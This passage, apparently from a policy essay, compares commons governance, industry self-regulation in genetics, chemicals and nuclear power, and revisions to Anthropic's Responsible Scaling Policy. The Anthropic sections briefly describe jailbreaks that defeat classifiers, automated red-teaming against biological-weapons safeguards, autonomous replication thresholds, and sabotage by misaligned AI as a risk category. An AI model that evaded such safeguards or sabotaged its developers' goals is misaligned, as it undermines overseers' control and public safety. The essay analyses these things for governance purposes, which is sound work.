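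| Benefits in proportion to costs | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
| Monitoring | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Government lets users make rules | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
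| Nested organisation | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Every feature was associated with success, and all the associations except the one for nesting were statistically significant at the 5% level. Having monitors who answer to the users was most strongly associated with success. The ability to change the rules, the feature most relevant to keeping pace, ranked near the middle.

The counts do not establish that the features caused the success. A study of 95 community-managed forests in India, which Cox and colleagues discuss, found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. Many case studies also left out at least one principle, so some rows are based on very few cases. For example, only five communities clearly lacked rules that suited local conditions.

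Cox and colleagues took most seriously the objection that the principles leave out outside forces. Some researchers had found that irrigation communities with closer links to towns and markets cooperated less, and that villages near markets in Papua New Guinea had probably overfished the most valuable species. A market can take control of a resource away from its users. It can also give them other ways to earn a living, so that they have less to lose if, for example, a fishery fails. When a community had done well for a long time and then struggled with something new, such as a timber market, the reviewers could enter it as both a historical case and a modern one, so the same community could count as a success and a failure.

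In *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016) asked which features work together. They recoded 69 of the cases, covering forests, irrigation systems and fisheries. Their stricter definition of success ruled out serious conflict and distrust as well as damage to the resource, and 39 cases met it. The successful cases had 8.7 of the 11 features on average, and the unsuccessful ones had 4.3. Among the fisheries, every case with more than nine features succeeded and none with fewer than six did.

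They then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that treats each case as a combination of features that are present or absent and uses logic to find the smallest combinations that occur with an outcome. No single feature was enough for success. Rules that suited local conditions and benefits in proportion to costs were common in the successful cases and rare in the others, whatever the resource. Failure was more likely where a community lacked these two features as well as graduated sanctions and accountable monitors. Clear limits on membership mattered more for resources that move, like tuna, and monitoring for stationary ones.

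Among both the irrigation systems and the forests, a successful combination had every feature except users' participation in changing the rules. Some communities therefore did well under rules that most of their members could not change. This may be true only while conditions are steady. The researchers recorded whether users could revise the rules but not how often or how quickly they did, so we can't tell from the data.

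The findings are further limited by missing data, since only 27 of the 69 cases had complete information. Baggio and colleagues reran the analysis twice, assuming first that every unrecorded feature was absent and then that it was present, and the combinations linked to success changed. They advised against treating any combination as a recipe for success.

### When the resource changes during play

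Researchers who run experiments can change the resource themselves, which no case study allows. Ostrom describes the game behind many laboratory studies of shared resources. Each player divides a fixed amount of time, *e*, between a job that pays a wage *w* and a common resource. A player who puts *x* hours into the resource earns

*w*(*e* − *x*) + (*x* / *X*) × *F*(*X*)

where *X* is the hours everyone puts in and *F*(*X*) is what they harvest together. The harvest rises at first, but beyond some point extra hours add less than the wage.

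Suppose eight players share a resource that returns *F*(*X*) = 23*X* − 0.25*X*² for *X* total hours of work, and each could earn a wage of 5 per hour elsewhere. Their combined gain over the wage is highest, at 324, when they work 36 hours in total. If each player considers only their own earnings, they work 64 hours and the gain drops to 128, so an agreement to stop at 36 is worth 196 to the group. If a drought then reduces the 23 to 14, the best total falls to 18 hours, and a group that still works the agreed 36 gains nothing over the wage, even though everyone is following a rule that was ideal when they made it.

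Real groups can do better than this if they know a change may come. Therese Lindahl, Anne-Sophie Crépin and Caroline Schill had small groups of students harvest a shared resource that regrew between rounds, and let them talk. For some groups, regrowth would drop sharply if the stock fell below a certain level. These groups managed the resource more efficiently than groups that faced no such drop. The researchers argued that the threat had made them communicate better, both in committing to cooperate and in working out how the resource behaved. *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a 2025 review, likewise concluded that communication lets users adjust their rules promptly to the state of a resource.

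The experimenters told the students that the drop existed, a warning Maine's urchin divers did not have. The students also played for only an hour or two, and for modest sums rather than their livelihoods. The result is good evidence that a known threshold can encourage restraint, but it provides little evidence about a threshold that people discover by crossing it.

Talking does not remove conflicts of interest either. In irrigation games, players upstream take water before those downstream, and everyone must pay to maintain the canal. Baggio and colleagues report that inequality among players strongly affected how well groups cooperated. When upstream players take too much, those downstream have little reason to keep paying.

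### Familiar shocks and new ones

Some communities build the response to a shock into the rule itself. In the *acequias*, the communal irrigation ditches of the Taos Valley in New Mexico, members normally receive water in proportion to the land they own. When water is short, everyone instead gets enough to survive. Cox and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in Peruvian irrigation communities. The farmers lose almost no time deciding what to do because they agreed on the response before the drought began.

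Such rules work because droughts recur. Farmers know from experience what a dry year looks like and how much water a household needs. Each also expects to run short at some time, so a rule that protects whoever is short is easy to accept. When a shock is new, people have neither this experience nor this expectation.

Oguzhan Cifdaloz, John Anderies and colleagues examined this difference in 2010 with a mathematical model of rice farming, based on the Pumpa irrigation system in Nepal. Farmers there change how they share water as the supply falls, for example by taking turns. In the model, these arrangements coped well with the kinds of variation the farmers knew, but being so closely fitted to them left the system vulnerable to other kinds. The model simplifies one small system, so it shows how such fragility can arise but not how common it is.

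Maine's lobster rules have a similar history. Notched tails, size limits and trap limits address overfishing, which had threatened the fishery before, but they don't stop the water from warming. Dietz and colleagues acknowledged that guarding against unlikely but severe events can look wasteful in the short run. For a lobster fisher, such caution means throwing back legal-sized lobsters in a good year.

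## Self-regulation in genetics, chemicals and nuclear power

Fishers and farmers make rules about a resource they depend on and can see declining. Scientists and companies have also written safety rules for hazards that their own work creates, even though much of the harm would fall on other people. Three American examples are the guidelines for recombinant DNA, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which nuclear companies inspect one another's plants.

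### The recombinant DNA guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, creating what is known as recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In 1974 a small group of American molecular biologists called for a worldwide moratorium on such experiments until scientists could assess the risks.

In February 1975, 150 scientists met for three days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They replaced the moratorium with a scheme that required stricter containment for experiments that seemed more dangerous, and they put off some experiments. They had almost no data on the risks. The organisers had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and an NIH committee began work straight after the meeting.

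The rules agreed at Asilomar could not be enforced, and they soon began to weaken. Donald Fredrickson, who was the NIH's director in 1976, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by that spring scientists were drifting away from the agreement and some towns were threatening to regulate or ban the research themselves. The NIH issued its guidelines that June.

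The guidelines were not law either, but the federal government funded most of the research. LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the NIH committee, explains in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists knew they could lose their funding if they broke the rules. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without authorisation. The NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. It could not penalise private companies this way, though some, including Genentech and Eli Lilly, voluntarily submitted their plans to the committee.

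By Fredrickson's account, the science moved so fast that the guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. The recognition lag was therefore short, but the NIH had set out no procedure for making the frequent revisions it had promised.

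The committee began revising the guidelines in January 1977 and proposed a complete rewrite that September. The proposal then went through a public hearing, more meetings of experts, a review by the NIH's parent department, a second round of public comment and a second hearing. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate the research, and opponents filed two lawsuits, one to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. The new guidelines took effect in January 1979, two years after the committee began.

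As the DNA guidelines aged, they were too strict, unlike an ageing cap on fishing boats, and kept requiring precautions that the evidence no longer supported. Walters estimates that the episode set the research back by two or three years at most. He had helped to run the system and admired it, so his estimate may be too low, but he also thinks the lack of a procedure for revising the rules was perhaps a bigger problem than their original strictness.

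The 1979 guidelines exempted many experiments, lowered the containment needed for others, and provided for continuous revision, including the removal of unneeded rules. In 1980 and 1981 some Asilomar organisers wanted to abolish the committee and make the remaining rules voluntary. The NIH kept the committee and relaxed the rules in steps. By about 1982 little oversight remained, and local institutions handled most of it. The evidence for relaxing the rules has held up, though the scientists also had an interest in the outcome.

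### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, including companies that had nothing to do with the leak. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

The industry's US trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, called for ongoing reductions in waste without specifying an amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress each year. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes,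 but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 paper by the management scholars King and Lenox, tested whether members had reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. It used the emissions reports that plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies were members.

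A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so they weighted each by its toxicity. A plant's total for the year was

*E* = Σ (*e* / *r*)

where *e* is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released, *r* is the size in pounds of an accidental spill that would require emergency action, and Σ means adding up the results for all 246 chemicals. For arsenic *r* is 1, and for isopropyl alcohol it is 5,000, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. King and Lenox then predicted each plant's total from its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant that emitted more than predicted was dirtier than its peers. Each company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

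Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join, but members improved no faster than non-members. In the simplest comparison they improved more slowly, though only by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, a test that relies only on companies that joined or left during the study. The evidence that members improved more slowly is therefore weaker than the evidence that they improved no faster.

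The industry as a whole cut toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, the average yearly reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it.

They also explain why a trade association differs from a fishing community. Fishers who take too many fish soon have fewer to catch. Chemical companies suffer from their own pollution mainly when it harms the industry's reputation, and an association can protect that reputation by changing what people think while the pollution continues.

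Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for the kind of company that joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across their sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years of progress.

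The same researchers found the reverse for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar ones outside, gave a benefit of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It makes sense that a voluntary programme would reduce accidents more than pollution, because an explosion injures a company's own workers and can stop production, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions.

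The association tightened its checks slowly, as the dates in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) show. In 1996, members began to review one another's management systems. When callers asked members' plants in 1998 for information that the programme required them to share, only a quarter provided it. In 2002 the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors, which it required from 2005. Members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round, nearly two decades after the programme began.

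Outside certification, the obvious remedy for companies that adopted the codes on paper but ignored them in practice, had little measurable effect. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible change in emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant change in accidents across 1,136 plants. The auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its environmental and safety performance, but a company could have such a system and still pollute as much as before.

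Membership in Responsible Care may even have reduced government pressure. Li and Khanna's *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2018) reports that members had fewer planned safety inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The industry still uses the model. In February 2026, Canada's chemical industry association agreed to adopt the American certification system, according to Chemical Processing's *ACC, Canada's CIAC Align Responsible Care Certifications* (2026).

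Fast-changing technology does not explain these results. A chemical plant's emissions often stay level for years and then drop when the company installs new equipment. But the programme did fall behind the law. Li and colleagues write that government regulation had caught up with Responsible Care's requirements by 2002. Only the association could force an update, and executives of member companies sat on its board. The association usually offered help to companies that lagged.

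### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence, and the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first detailed study of INPO. The companies were hostages in the sense that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them.

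INPO sends teams that include experienced plant operators to inspect each site. In the early 2010s, these teams covered 104 reactors belonging to 26 companies and visited every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. INPO grades the plants and shows the grades to the companies' chief executives at a private meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

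Under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, all reactor owners contribute if the damage from one plant's accident exceeds that plant's own insurance, so each has a direct financial stake in how the others operate. The blogger Jack Devanney writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which makes membership voluntary only in theory.

American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the Three Mile Island accident and over 90% of the time by the late 2000s, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A plant that runs reliably is probably well managed, but running time does not measure the risk of a meltdown. The improvement is also hard to attribute to INPO, the industry's self-regulatory body, because all the companies belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and government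 regulation also changed after the accident.

People who have studied INPO disagree about why it worked. Claims Journal credits the involvement of chief executives and frank private reviews, and plays down federal authority. Rees gives more weight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. In King and Lenox's summary, he called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". He also noted that there were few companies and that government regulation limited competition among them.

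Events at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, support Rees. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, reports in its *Peach Bottom Chronology* that INPO found the owner's performance still declining in December 1985, and that INPO's president wrote to the company's chairman the next month that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". In March 1987, fourteen months after the letter, the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators on duty in the control room had been persistently inattentive, some of them asleep, and managers had failed to correct them.

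The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports that the shutdown cost the company about $250 million. Nearly all of that went on changes to the plant and replacement electricity, though it also included the company's share of a $1.25 million fine, then the largest in the agency's history. In January 1988 INPO's president wrote again, criticising the company's management. John Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the regulator, noting that it raised no substantive new issues. Three Mile Island Alert records that he resigned five days later.

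INPO had found the problem well before the NRC acted, but its private warnings did not get it fixed. INPO's later letter had more influence because the plant had already been idle for ten months. A single scandal can't show how often private warnings succeed, because there is little public record when a company heeds one.

INPO also had an easier task than the NIH committee in one respect, because Three Mile Island had halted nuclear development in the United States. Its inspectors could return to much the same reactors every two years and check whether people were running them better. INPO could raise its standards as it learned, and a company that fell behind faced pressure from its peers, its insurers and eventually the NRC. INPO still works closely with the NRC, and they jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), on nuclear safety.

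### Enforcement and speed

Government agencies controlled the grants that genetics researchers needed and the permission that nuclear plants needed to operate. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had nothing comparable, and its members did no better than other companies on pollution. This fits King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needs sanctions from well-informed outsiders. But the cases also differ in the hazard, the number of organisations and the strength of competition, any of which could account for the results.

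King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that the more effective programmes have outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for making new rules. The certification studies suggest that impartial checks do little without outside pressure, at least when auditors check management systems rather than actual emissions.

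Government involvement slowed self-regulation. The NIH's funding made scientists take the guidelines seriously, but it also brought in the department, Congress and the courts. The committee drafted one revision in about eight months, and it took sixteen more to come into force. Frontier AI developers do not depend on government grants for most of their work. They compete far harder than regulated electricity companies did, and an industry body such as their Frontier Model Forum has no regulator like the NRC backing it, though some governments have begun to write laws on safety frameworks.

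Of the three technologies, only recombinant DNA was changing fast, and its rules became easier to revise just as the evidence suggested they should be relaxed. Most of the scientists bound by the rules wanted this too. If the research had turned out to be more dangerous than expected, the committee would have had to place new restrictions on the same scientists, and nobody knows how quickly it could have done that.

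## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy through nine versions

Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) much faster than the NIH could revise its genetics guidelines. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic only has to publish the new text by the day it takes effect.

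It made eight revisions in under three years, according to the changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Version | In effect from | Days since previous version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | | First if-then commitments |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 | Less frequent tests, looser testing rules, new threshold for AI research ability |
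| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 | More insiders excluded from the security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 | Clearer threshold for AI research ability |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Trust gains powers over external review |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 | New wording for the novel weapons threshold |
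| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 | AI research threshold revised again, new rules on who sees full Risk Reports |

Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods improve sixfold a year. At that rate, they improved nearly sevenfold in the 13 months between versions 1.0 and 2.0 and about fourfold in the nine months between 2.2 and 3.0, but by less than a quarter in the longest of the four gaps between versions since then. Few rule-makers revise their rules this often. How much protection the revisions gave depends on how each rule changed.

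### Testing and security rules, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic built the first RSP around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Its models in 2023 needed ASL-2. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, which has one standard for preventing misuse and another for preventing theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

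That promise depended on tests that would catch a dangerous model early. Anthropic at first allowed three months between rounds of testing, then extended this to six in version 2.0. The company explained that the shorter interval had led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. On the day it released version 2.0, Anthropic also disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days late.

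Anthropic had missed a deadline and responded partly by moving it, which lengthened the possible recognition lag, although rushed tests may well be worse. At the sixfold annual pace, training methods improve by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six. Version 2.0 also kept a second trigger, which called for new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods.

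The first version had also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that tests had to give warning early enough that training could still scale up six times before the model crossed a capability threshold. Better training methods alone could use up such a buffer in a year. Version 2.0 replaced it with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's abilities, and required Anthropic to argue that the model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. Anthropic wrote that the science of testing was too immature to support a precise buffer, and admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish one. Immature testing is a good reason to doubt the number six but a weaker reason to drop the number altogether, since a developer that can't measure how close a model is to a dangerous threshold would normally want a larger buffer.

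Anthropic reported two other lapses. It had changed its tests of autonomous work without updating the policy, and some tests had omitted basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged that each of the four lapses had posed at most a minimal risk to safety. It concluded that it should track its compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility.

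Version 2.0 also changed the threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Originally, a model with this ability would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made the threshold a checkpoint that leads to more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic described the original threshold as a stopgap, set while it was still working out which abilities were dangerous, and no longer thought that this level of ability called for ASL-3 safeguards. Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's own statements for this revised view of the hazard.

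In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complex, because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The old promise would soon have mattered, since Anthropic activated ASL-3 that May. In February 2026, it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

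On May 14, 2025, version 2.2 narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard already didn't cover highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, and Anthropic now excluded other sophisticated insiders too. It argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that they were more likely to do this through a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards, than through one of the few employees able to steal the weights. Anthropic activated the standard later that month.

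The argument is reasonable, but the new text loosened the rule by requiring less protection for the same model, and Anthropic made the change just before it had to comply. An outsider cannot tell whether the company had found the protection unnecessary or realized it would not be ready.

Anthropic also expanded the policy to cover more dangers in these years. Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI research, and required reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons. By mid-2025 the RSP covered more dangers than the original had, but its rules for testing were less specific.

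### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The changelog explains version 2.0 rule by rule, but it describes version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and refers readers to the announcement. Anyone who wants a full list of the changes in version 3.0 has to compare the old and new texts.

In that announcement, Anthropic (2026) reviewed what the earlier versions had achieved. The need to meet ASL-3 had pushed the company to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' questions and a model's answers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months of the first RSP, and California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require such frameworks.

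Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it clear evidence of danger to show to governments and rivals. But its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

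The trial illustrates a kind of recognition lag that frequent revision cannot fix. Fisheries managers survey the same species of lobster every year, but by the time a year-long study of an AI model is finished, people may have stopped using that model. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards despite the uncertainty. That was cautious, but a company that acts because it is unsure has a weak case for telling others they must act too.

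Anthropic faced two other difficulties. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth and done little about AI safety. The safeguards for more capable models also looked too hard for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had called security good enough to stop the most capable states "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

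Its central argument was that keeping risk low requires collective action, because the total risk depends on every frontier developer and not on one company's safeguards alone. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research on leading models or influence policy, and the world might end up less safe.

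This goes further than Hardin's argument about the pasture. A herder who keeps one animal back bears the loss himself but still helps the pasture a little, whereas Anthropic argues that one developer's restraint could do net harm. This assumes that rivals would not slow down in response to a pause, and that the pausing company's influence outweighs the risk its own models add. Anthropic offered no estimate of either. Every developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if all of them act on it, none will stop first.

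### Company plans and industry recommendations

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it believes the whole industry should do. A table covers four dangers: known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by misaligned AI (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend), and the automation of research. For each danger, it lists a capability threshold, Anthropic's own plan and a recommendation for every frontier developer.

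The two columns can differ widely, as in the entry for novel weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers of a model that could help create such weapons make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not use it, or a stolen copy, to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to RAND's SL4, one level below the standard that RAND considered impossible for now. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and recommend countermeasures to policymakers. In earlier versions, it promised "not to train or deploy" a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

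Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards each future level would need. It instead recommends a convincing argument that a model is safe, because it had found lists of controls too rigid. Arguments are easier to adapt to changing technology than lists, but they are harder to enforce, and Anthropic acknowledged that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

The novel weapons threshold changed again three months later. In version 3.0, it covered models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert backing make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Since version 3.3, it has covered models that could substitute for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in work on weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new threshold includes less destructive weapons but requires the model to provide more help. A model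 that assists experts but can't replace a specialist might have met only the old threshold, while a model that can replace one, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, might meet only the new one. It is therefore unclear from the texts alone whether the rule became looser or stricter.

### Three clauses about competitors

An appendix to the policy contains three competitor clauses, which make some of Anthropic's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automating AI research. In November 2026, Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

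The first clause applies when Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it has done so or lost its lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a similarly strong argument. Anthropic must then match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary.

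The third clause applies when a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but does not have to delay anything.

Suppose three developers are each a few months from a highly capable model. Anthropic and one rival have strong safeguards, and the third company does not. The first clause does not apply because nobody has a clear lead. The second does not apply because it depends on all the competitors being careful. The third requires effort but does not require a delay. So in a close race with one careless competitor, no clause obliges Anthropic to wait, even though the pressure to cut corners is greatest in close races.

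The second clause nonetheless resembles the conditional cooperation seen in experiments on shared resources. It commits Anthropic in advance to join a general improvement in safety, which gives a rival that knows this more reason to begin one. Fishers can check whether others are cooperating by counting their traps, but Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies and will have to use its judgment. It would judge its competitors' security and safeguards largely from what they choose to disclose.

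After readers pointed out unclear wording, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that the clauses do not prevent it from being more cautious. It wrote that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer even where none of the clauses applies.

### The charge of broken promises

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the move from version 2.2 to 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. He also thought that flexibility had become the policy's basic design principle, so its exact wording mattered less than before, though he still expected it to have some influence on Anthropic's actions.

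Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version at Anthropic, anticipated the objection in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026). He noted that the company had always been able to revise the RSP. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Karnofsky accepted that people could easily have believed Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and he held the company responsible for that impression. But he supported nearly all the changes and thought some of the old requirements had been distorting the company's safety work.

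A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post rejected this account. Over several years, Anthropic employees had told the commenter that they would revise the policy as they learned what worked, but none had said that it held only if competitors adopted something similar. The commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant the commitment to be conditional, it could easily have written the condition into the policy.

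The policy's wording supports the critics. Version 2.2 opens by calling the RSP a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and an ordinary reader would take that as a promise. The warning that Karnofsky mentions applied to a situation in which competitors failed to follow. Yet Anthropic gave up the commitment based on a forecast, since it wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while less careful ones continued, had "not yet arisen".

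Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. Someone senior at Anthropic was therefore already arguing for it around the time the company publicly repeated the old promise in version 2.2.

The best defence of the change is that, if Anthropic was right that no single company could meet the higher standards, it would eventually have had to stop, break its promise or weaken the standards by redefining them. Announcing the change early, with reasons, was more honest than breaking the promise or redefining the standards, and the company would have faced stronger commercial pressure if it had waited until a finished model was ready for release. But Anthropic could also have stopped, which was the purpose of the promise.

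Both sides accept that Anthropic could rewrite the RSP whenever it chose, but they disagree about how serious the consequences should be for a company that does so. A developer that lawfully drops a promise can still lose the trust of people who relied on it, and they will have less reason to believe its next one. In October 2026, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but called that culture still inadequate (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026).

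### The Roadmap's first eight months

Version 3.0 replaced binding promises about future models with the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most of them with dates. Anthropic can miss or change a goal without breaking the policy, but it has to report what happened. It has also promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. The public deadlines are meant to make different parts of the company cooperate on work that brings in no revenue.

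By October 19, 2026, Anthropic had moved five goals to its archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which preserves their original wording. Anthropic counted four as completed and retired the fifth.

The clearest success was in red-teaming, or attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for jailbreaks. In February it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all those outsiders combined at getting past its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. It expressed only moderate confidence that it would meet its target date of January 1, 2027, but completed the work on October 6, nearly three months early.

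Anthropic tested the automated system on 24 combinations of eight questions from its bounties on biological weapons and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks or months for the bounties. Anthropic designed, ran and marked the test itself, so an outside replication would be useful. If the result holds, automating the search has greatly reduced recognition lag for this safeguard, because the company can find a hole in two days instead of weeks.

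The retired goal concerned Claude's Constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company had planned to check its training data against the document and thoroughly test its methods for detecting misaligned models by October 1. It reported that it had done much of this, including keeping the public text up to date, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than planned. It had also stopped routine checks of the training data because they turned up nothing that existing reviews had missed.

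On October 19, Anthropic withdrew the goal while it considered which goals would do the most for alignment. Part of that looks like learning from experience, as with the checks that found nothing, but the shortfall in testing does not. Anthropic set no new alignment goal to make up for that shortfall, beyond a minimum promise to keep the public text current.

Other entries show how easily Anthropic can move a deadline. One security project was a small-scale simulation of how the company would work under extreme precautions such as isolated networks. Ten days before the first phase was due in May, Anthropic postponed it to September 30 to free people for broader security improvements. In October it judged that it had "broadly" achieved the project's substance, though it had given little attention to physical security. Anthropic also finished a report on how long to keep customers' data, three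 days ahead of the deadline. It then decided not to set a public goal for the follow-up because it thought internal processes would be enough.

Outsiders can see all of this only because Anthropic logged it. Under the earlier versions, they would have struggled to learn that a security project had been delayed by four and a half months. But the log does not affect whether Anthropic may train or release a model, which the old safety levels were supposed to control.

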